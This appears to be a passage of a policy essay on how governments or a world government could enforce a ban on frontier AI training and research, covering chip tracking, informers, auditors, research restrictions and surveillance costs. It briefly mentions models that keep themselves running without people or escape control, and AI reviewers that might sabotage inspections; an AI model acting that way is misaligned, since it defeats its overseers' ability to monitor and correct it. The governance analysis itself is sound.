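They would be far more useful for enforcing a looser limit. Aguirre's plan, as Koopmanschap and Barten summarise it, would forbid only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and a run of that size would take the same hidden cluster about eight years. If only models trained with that much compute are dangerous, a government could catch most violators by looking for large buildings. But nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount. If it fell threefold each year, the work of a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take only 10²⁴ FLOP after about six years. A limit of 16 chips would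 have to shrink to a single chip in two and a half years to give the same protection.

Electricity records have much the same weakness as satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which inspectors could visit within weeks. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 100 kilowatts, which is still manageable, but millions of ordinary businesses draw that much too. Peter Barnett adds that if developers learn to train one large model across many small sites, even clusters that seem harmless individually could contribute to a forbidden training run.

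### Chips that people already own

Investigators could also work from sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of estimates of who has the world's AI computing power. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to particular companies. Most of the world's AI computing power belongs to a few large American companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Chinese companies own another 1.12 million chips, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

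Most of those 3.36 million chips are probably not hidden. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists small cloud companies, government-supported AI projects, ordinary businesses and research laboratories among their owners. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, openly runs 850 megawatts of data centres. The 3.36 million presumably also include chips smuggled to China, since Epoch AI leaves those out of its main figure for China. Koopmanschap and Barten make a rough guess that a fuller search would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 each or 62,500 clusters of 16.

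Even for the traced chips, Epoch AI estimates ownership from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. It does not record which country a chip is in, so an inspector who knew that Microsoft owned a chip still wouldn't know which building to visit. Locations are public for a much smaller share of chips. When Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* appeared, the 13 large American sites in its database held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, some 15% of the world total at the time. A government could learn far more by seizing the manufacturers' and distributors' records, but if someone had secretly resold a chip, those records would lead only to its first buyer.

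Most of the world's AI computing would still come under control quickly, because so much of it is in a few places. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. The five largest together have the power of about 4.9 million, which is more than all of China is thought to have.

However, Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If a government found 99.9% of 20.2 million chips, about 20,000 would still be missing. That would be enough to train a leading model if they were all in one place, but satellites would probably reveal them. Splitting them into clusters of legal size would make them very hard to find, but each cluster would then need years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

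### Informers and instruments

People may reveal hidden computing that satellites and sales records miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. The three that rely on equipment are security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The three that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle expose a violation by itself, so a violator would have to evade all six.

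The layers that rely on equipment still have unsolved technical problems, but those that rely on people could start almost immediately and should work best against big projects. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on its GPT-4 model, not counting staff at its partner Microsoft, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. If each person in a secret project had a 1% chance of informing on it in a given year, a project with 500 people would have a 99% chance of exposure within the year, and one with five people would have a 5% chance. The 1% is invented, and the Soviet weapons programme shows that the true rate can be far lower when a state guards the secret, but large projects would still be more likely to be exposed than small ones.

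Baker and colleagues therefore limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They trust satellite images and surprise inspections less than Koopmanschap and Barten do, and treat both as supplements because a determined cheat could evade them. They also expect any fixed limit to fail eventually, because better chips and algorithms will leave governments unable to stop people from using a given amount of compute or reaching a given capability. They would use the time gained to prepare defences.

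### Which mistakes a government could undo

A government that starts late or makes mistakes may be able to recover some of the control it has lost. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Peter Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could reverse each one.

| Peter Barnett's judgement | Ways of losing control |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain too much influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules |
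| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new ones; training across many small sites becomes practical; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; the balance of power between states changes |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms improve; a new kind of AI needs far less compute; somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases one; somebody releases a model that can keep itself running without people |

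These are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible. A government that loses track of chips can search for them again later, but it can't make people forget an algorithm. Ordinary training also leaves copies of a model on many machines, and nobody yet knows how an owner could prove that every copy had been deleted.

Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build something worse, even if it would do no great harm itself. It could therefore become too late for a ban before any disaster has happened. He thinks governments may recognise a point of no return only after they have passed it, and recommends that they start tracking chips now, whether or not they ever want a ban.

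A world government would by definition remove three of the 15 problems: states that refuse inspection, the lack of anyone to enforce the rules, and shifts in power between rival states. It would remove none of the five that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse.

### Under a single authority

The greatest practical advantage of a world government would be that it could enter any site. Peter Barnett regards military data centres as a serious obstacle to any treaty, because a state may refuse to show them even if they contain nothing forbidden. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A world government would have no foreign bases to negotiate over and would not have to exempt its armed forces from inspection, though they might well ask for an exemption. It could also do without much of the technology that Baker and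 colleagues want for keeping each side's secrets from the other's inspectors.

A world government's police could use the same methods everywhere. Scher and colleagues rate each method of finding chips twice, once for a government searching its own territory and once for states checking each other. Sting operations, in which police pose as buyers or sellers of chips, are very useful at home against clusters of 16 to 100 chips but have no role across borders. Programmes that pay owners to hand in their chips are also very useful at home against such clusters, but only somewhat useful internationally. Under a world government, all territory is home territory, so its advantage over states checking each other would be greatest for clusters too small for satellites to find.

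Buying back missing chips could be a bargain. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a million would cost $31 billion. Even at five times that price, they would cost about $155 billion, less than Amazon alone plans to spend on equipment and buildings this year. The shogunate paid idle gunsmiths for similar reasons. But a buyback attracts the people who value their chips least, and a group close to building a superintelligent machine would be unlikely to sell.

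A world government would also lose one of the six layers of verification, national intelligence agencies. These agencies help verify a treaty because they work for rival governments and want to catch each other cheating, and a world government would have no rivals.

Small clusters would remain a problem even for a government that could enter any building. Ten thousand two-person teams, each visiting one building every working day, would need about four and a half years to inspect ten million buildings. A world government could afford that many inspectors. But 16 chips draw only about as much power as two or three home electric-car chargers, and someone could install them the day after the inspectors left.

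Chips already sold would be the other lasting difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if no new chips escape, the search only has to deal with those that existed when the rules began. These will gradually fail. Suppose a tenth break each year. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, the surviving chips' total capacity still grows 2.7-fold a year relative to what is needed. If the compute needed halves only every five years, the two effects nearly cancel out. If progress is slower than that, the hidden chips become less dangerous every year.

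## Expert judgement on how far a ban would cut research

Hidden chips become less dangerous only if AI methods improve slowly, so a government that wanted a lasting halt would have to restrict research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think a halt would fail without it. If methods kept improving threefold a year, inspectors would have to keep lowering the chip limit until it covered ordinary home computers.

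Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress, and inspectors might get little warning of the next jump. Somebody might also succeed with a different kind of AI, perhaps one modelled on the brain, that doesn't need many chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that much more efficient methods exist, because people learn from far less data than today's systems do.

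Their draft agreement would therefore ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and ways to train a model across many unmonitored sites. States would have to stop people from funding, teaching, publishing or hosting such work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would stay legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general. An international office would classify sensitive research as either banned or "controlled", which scientists could do under supervision, and it could revise these classifications as the field changed.

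Each country would set its own penalties. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. But they expect much of the compliance to come from the appeal of money and respectability, because most researchers want a legal job. One precedent they cite is a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects.

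### Who would carry on

In a June 2026 paper, Scher asks how governments could check that a research ban was working, and considers three kinds of violator. The first is a state with a "secret Manhattan Project", hidden data centres and staff who are very good at security. The second is an established organisation such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which has great expertise but generally obeys the law. It could keep selling its existing models but could not develop better ones. The third is rogue academics and others with little money, who may believe in what they are doing. Scher expects this third group to progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a fundamentally new approach.

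Under a world government, state projects, established companies and rogue researchers would all survive in some form. There would be no foreign states, but an army, a security service or the ruler's own office could run the same kind of secret project and hide it just as well. The established companies would probably cause the least trouble, since the authorities would know where they were and could close them. Rogue researchers would be much as Scher describes them, except that they could not flee abroad.

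Organised crime doesn't fit neatly into Scher's list. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* predicts that if the West outlawed the technology, research would move to rogue states, criminals and terrorists, who might build black-market versions from leaked code. A world government would leave no independent rogue states, but criminal gangs could still exist. A gang might have plenty of money, but it would have to recruit from a small profession that the police were already watching.

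### The 28 mechanisms

Scher lists 28 ways to detect or prevent forbidden research and sorts them by what they target. Five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, should make violations less likely but do not strictly verify anything.

| Target | Number | Examples | What a world government would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Informers, intelligence work, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Police could search anywhere, but informers would have no foreign refuge |
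| Known organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, approval of research plans, review before publication | Inspectors would not need another state's consent |
| Known chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods, software that reads what AI systems produce | Little, except where officials control the chips |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Better security at AI companies, limits on models that can do AI research | No rival state would be trying to steal them |

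Scher expects informers and intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects, and automated checks the best way of watching known organisations. He also rates highly the idea of having inspectors read the code for large training runs and look for methods that were new since the ban. A hidden group might invent a method on a few chips, but it could not try it in a monitored data centre without revealing it. That would help with the dangerous partnership between a small laboratory and an official who controls confiscated computers, provided the inspectors did not work for that official.

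Scher thinks the hardest problem is a data centre that the authorities don't know about. None of the checks on known chips would apply there.

### Rewards, warrants and auditors

Scher lists informers first among ways to find secret projects. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret laboratory might have too little money for fines to cover the rewards, so a world government would have to pay them out of taxes. With $2 billion, it could pay 200 informers $10 million each. That should tempt many technicians, though perhaps not someone who believes in the project or runs it with two old friends.

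An underground project may face many potential informers. According to IFP, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Signing a letter is much easier than reporting a colleague to the police, but a project that recruited from these companies could not assume that everyone it approached would be sympathetic.

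The draft treaty would offer asylum to informers and their families, which a world government could not do. Scher also suggests that leaders publicly declare secret AI work a serious offence, even if done on a superior's orders. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. An order like that might expose a disobedient department, but it would do little to expose secret work by the leader who gave it.

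Search warrants are useful because researchers tend to write down their ideas and results, so their files can reveal work that satellites would not detect. Treaties make such searches difficult. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. The draft AI agreement would give inspectors access within 24 hours, but normally no more than 20 times a year in any one country. Every member of its executive council would also have to approve each inspection. The United States and China would be the first members, so each could veto an inspection of itself.

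None of these limits would apply to a world government. But its police would still need a reason to suspect a particular address, and few judges would dare to authorise a search of the security service's offices.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place auditors in each other's AI companies. The auditors could walk around, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of computer use. Most of these companies reportedly already record their employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data, so an auditor would mainly need permission to view the recordings. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American plant since 1978.

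It would be very hard to train a large model secretly in a building full of auditors. But auditors can only watch organisations that the government knows about, and they would probably need AI to help review all the material. Scher warns that inspectors would have to make sure that nobody could trick the AI reviewers and that the reviewers were not sabotaging the inspection.

### Two guesses

Scher informally estimates that if such research became a crime, total effort on frontier AI would fall to about 1% to 10% of its previous level. He expects prison sentences and social stigma to deter people, and investors to withdraw. He offers no calculation, calls the figure speculative, and says it depends on whether people believe the government will enforce the law.

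A bolder estimate appears in *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction. The page predicts that a law against publishing better AI methods would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and almost every company, and that police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest. The page concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking, and that some might set up an underground network to share results.

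Scher's figure measures how much work gets done, while the 99.9% figure counts people, most of whom would never have published an AI algorithm anyway. The number of people who would ignore the law also depends on who counts as a potential researcher. If 0.1% ignored it, that would be five of the 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies, 70 of 70,000 conference-goers, or 20,000 of the 20 million people with some technical knowledge of AI, though few of those 20,000 could advance the field.

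Neither figure comes from data, and they are not independent, because Yudkowsky and Soares lead MIRI, which employs Scher and campaigns for a halt. Past bans have had a much wider range of effects. Soviet genetics nearly stopped for most of a decade, while more than half of China's Bitcoin mining apparently survived or soon restarted. AI research is more like genetics than mining in its need for colleagues and criticism, so Scher's range is believable for people outside government. The range could be far too low if the government kept its own laboratory, because one official project with confiscated data centres might amount to more than 10% of today's effort.

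Keeping results unpublished can hold back other researchers. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) recall that physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began withholding papers on nuclear fission early in the Second World War. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists, whose own measurements wrongly suggested that it would not, turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. However, the basic science of the bomb was already public, as the basic methods of modern AI are now.

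### What those guesses would mean in years

The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose methods now improve threefold a year, so that a 1,000-fold gain takes about 6.3 years (3^6.3 ≈ 1,000). After that gain, a single H100 could do in about a month what takes 16 of them five years with present methods. If a fraction *e* of the research effort survives a ban, the wait becomes

years = 6.3 ÷ *e*^*a*,

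where *a* describes how strongly speed depends on effort. If *a* is 1, a tenth of the effort gives a tenth of the speed. If *a* is ½, speed follows the square root of effort, and a tenth of the effort still gives about a third of the speed.

| Effort that survives | Years if speed is proportional to effort | Years if speed follows the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 63 | 20 |
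| 1% | 630 | 63 |

Switching between the two assumptions about speed makes as much difference as moving from one end of Scher's range to the other. The square root is plausible because competing companies often duplicate each other's work, and losing a duplicate slows progress only a little. But speed could also fall by more than effort, because people in hiding can't easily read each other's results or test their ideas on large computers.

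It also matters who stops. A member of MIRI's governance team has guessed that if the 500 most important researchers left, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the present rate. On that guess, these researchers, a tenth of the technical staff at top companies, are responsible for two-thirds of the progress. Progress would slow more than one would expect from the number of remaining researchers if these people obeyed the law because they had the most to lose, but less if a few of them went underground.

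A lucky discovery could also make progress faster than the average. Ho estimates that a discovery as large as the Transformer is equivalent to about 1.8 years of normal progress. For a movement working at a tenth of the old speed, it would save about 18 years.

The model might not hold if AI systems could do research. Suppose a ban cut human effort to 1%, but AI made each remaining researcher ten times as productive. Effective effort would be 10%, and the wait in the proportional case would fall from 630 years to 63. If AI made them a hundred times as productive, the ban would cause no delay. The rate of progress would not stay constant either, since better methods would produce better AI researchers, which might find the next methods faster. Scher points out that with AI researchers, a secret project would need only compute, so it could continue even if the government had scared off nearly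 every human expert.

### Would governments and companies obey?

The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet-policy researchers based at Georgia Tech, returned to the subject in June 2026 after Anthropic said it would be good to have the option of a pause. It argues that an effective pause would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply, and that many don't want to. The leading states do not trust each other enough to stop, would not let rivals inspect their best technology, and could not force a large country to obey even if they caught it cheating. The group tried to promote an international organisation to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and learned that designing an institution is much easier than getting rival states to commit to it.

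A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that no state has an interest in anybody building a technology that nobody can control. That is true, but governments would act on that interest only if they agreed that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. The Internet Governance Project disputes the idea that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful AI. A leader who shared its doubts would see advanced AI mostly as a military and commercial advantage.

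This is a strong objection to a treaty. A world government would have to deal only with the firms, which have offices, bank accounts and directors it could imprison. Scher suggests requiring at least five employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that no banned research is under way. He admits this would not work against a highly competent cheat, but it would make it harder for an ordinary company to break the law quietly.

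States also resist inspections because inspectors can spy. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

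Daley expects AI to produce a vicious circle in which states limit inspectors' access for fear of espionage, the limits leave doubts, and people use the doubts to demand more access. Under a treaty, the inspected state can refuse. A world government would have no foreign spies to fear, but nobody could tell it that it had inspected enough. Since it could never prove that there are no secret laboratories, its security service could always ask for more power.

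### Free speech

A ban on publishing methods is a ban on speech, which American law protects. Mark and Scher conclude that the US constitution probably protects the algorithms used to train AI, because people write them to communicate with other people, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein argued that export rules stopped him from teaching or publishing an encryption algorithm he had devised, and a federal court ruled that his software was a form of speech.

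If the US government classified AI research and tried to stop its publication, courts would presume this unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that a court would find that a speculative danger, even extinction, would meet this standard.

The government has met that standard at least once. In 1979 a federal court stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article that supposedly explained how to make a hydrogen bomb. A newspaper then published the information, and the government dropped the case. Prosecuting people after they publish may also fail to keep a secret, because a public trial may reveal more of what the government wants to hide.

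A world government would not have to adopt American law. It could hold secret trials, or even keep the list of forbidden ideas secret, as the rulers do in *The Star Fraction*. Researchers would then have to guess what was illegal. Most would probably stay well away from the subject, which would make the ban more effective and much more unjust.

### Defining the forbidden work

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a paper on verification, leaves open exactly which research governments should ban. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. A method that helps a medical program learn from fewer X-rays might also help a general model learn from less text.

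Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made this point in a debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, that Shapira hosted in November 2025. Ball argued that any legal definition of superintelligence would also cover systems that people want, such as one that solves the outstanding problems of mathematics without threatening anyone. He added that scientists can't tell whether such a machine is safe without building at least large parts of it. A ban would therefore need an exception for an approved group, which might become "a global governmental cartel".

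Tegmark replied that the law doesn't need to define superintelligence. Drug regulators make companies show that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms, without listing every possible birth defect. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to show that a system would not help terrorists or escape control. Ball doubted that anyone could show this for a technology with so many uses. He also expected threatened industries to use the regulator against competition, for example by demanding proof that a new model would not eliminate jobs.

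Tegmark's answer works for products, because a company has to apply for approval before selling them, but less well for research, because people in a secret laboratory would not apply. The government would still need a rule defining what police should look for. Scher suggests measurable substitutes, such as allowing no more than 5% of a model's training data to be computer code and requiring the model to score poorly on tests of AI research. Inspectors could check these rules fairly easily. However, the rules would also block useful programming tools, and nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

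### Only the least careful

If a ban deters people who respect the law and worry about the risks, those who continue will tend to be more reckless. *Why a research ban?* admits that some people in the industry openly say humanity should give way to AI, and that they might continue regardless of what anyone else thought. It answers that they would have little money and the police would be looking for them.

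Suppose underground work is ten times as dangerous for each step of progress, but progress is a hundred times slower. The danger in any one year falls to a tenth, but if the work eventually succeeds, the total danger is ten times greater. A ban could therefore help people who want time to make AI safe, as long as careful researchers succeed before the underground does, but it would make things worse if all the careful researchers gave up and the underground eventually succeeded.

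### How close to a police state?

Matthew Barnett predicted that halting algorithmic progress would require a global police state. The Internet Governance Project similarly says that an effective pause would mean "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide". The measures that Scher and colleagues consider vary widely in how many people they would affect.

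| Measure | Who would lose privacy or freedom | Existing parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for informers | Mainly people whom somebody reports | Rewards for reporting financial crime |
| Auditors and monitoring software | Staff of known AI organisations | Nuclear plants and secret government offices |
| Interviews, job checks and lie detectors | Thousands or tens of thousands of researchers | Screening of intelligence staff |
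| Review before publication | Scientists whose work comes close to the banned kind | Secrecy orders on patents |
| Software that reads what AI is asked and answers | Everyone who uses AI in a monitored data centre | AI companies' own filters |
| Bostrom's freedom tag | Everyone, all the time | None |

For most people, the measures aimed at researchers would be nothing like a police state. Watching 50,000 researchers would mean watching about one person in 160,000. For those researchers, life might resemble working in a nuclear weapons laboratory. The measures Scher lists include secure workplaces where they could not bring a phone, questioning people close to them, and sting operations to test whether they would join a secret project.

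Lie detectors could do particular harm. The CIA requires them, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. If a test wrongly flagged 5% of 50,000 innocent people, the police would have 2,500 false suspects. Scher would use even a weak signal, but only to prompt further investigation. Even being investigated is frightening under a government that nobody can leave.

The widest intrusion would come from software that reads what people ask AI systems and what the systems reply. It would look for models doing forbidden research, but it would also have to examine ordinary users' medical questions and private letters. Scher hopes automated checks could protect privacy by passing only suspicious cases to a person. But somebody could change the software's instructions to make it look for political dissent, and Scher warns that bad actors could misuse some of his mechanisms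 for political repression.

Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled AI carries a greater risk of tyranny, since whoever first controlled a superintelligent machine might gain unrivalled power. They think safeguards such as multilateral control and narrow legal powers could limit abuse. Yet in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a halt with three other courses and give it a middling risk of locking the world into something bad, such as a permanent dictatorship, and low ratings for the other main risks. They give light regulation of private companies the same middling rating for lock-in, and a race by the United States to dominate AI a high one. Multilateral control would not exist under a world government, so the risk from a halt would presumably be higher.

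Scher and colleagues also see restrictions on research as a way to avoid mass surveillance. Without such restrictions, governments might eventually have to monitor home computers, which the researchers call "certainly not morally desirable". Closely monitoring a few thousand experts might make it unnecessary to monitor everyone. In the illustration above, the 1,000-fold gain in efficiency that would give police reason to worry about single chips takes 630 years under the most favourable assumptions and 20 under the least.
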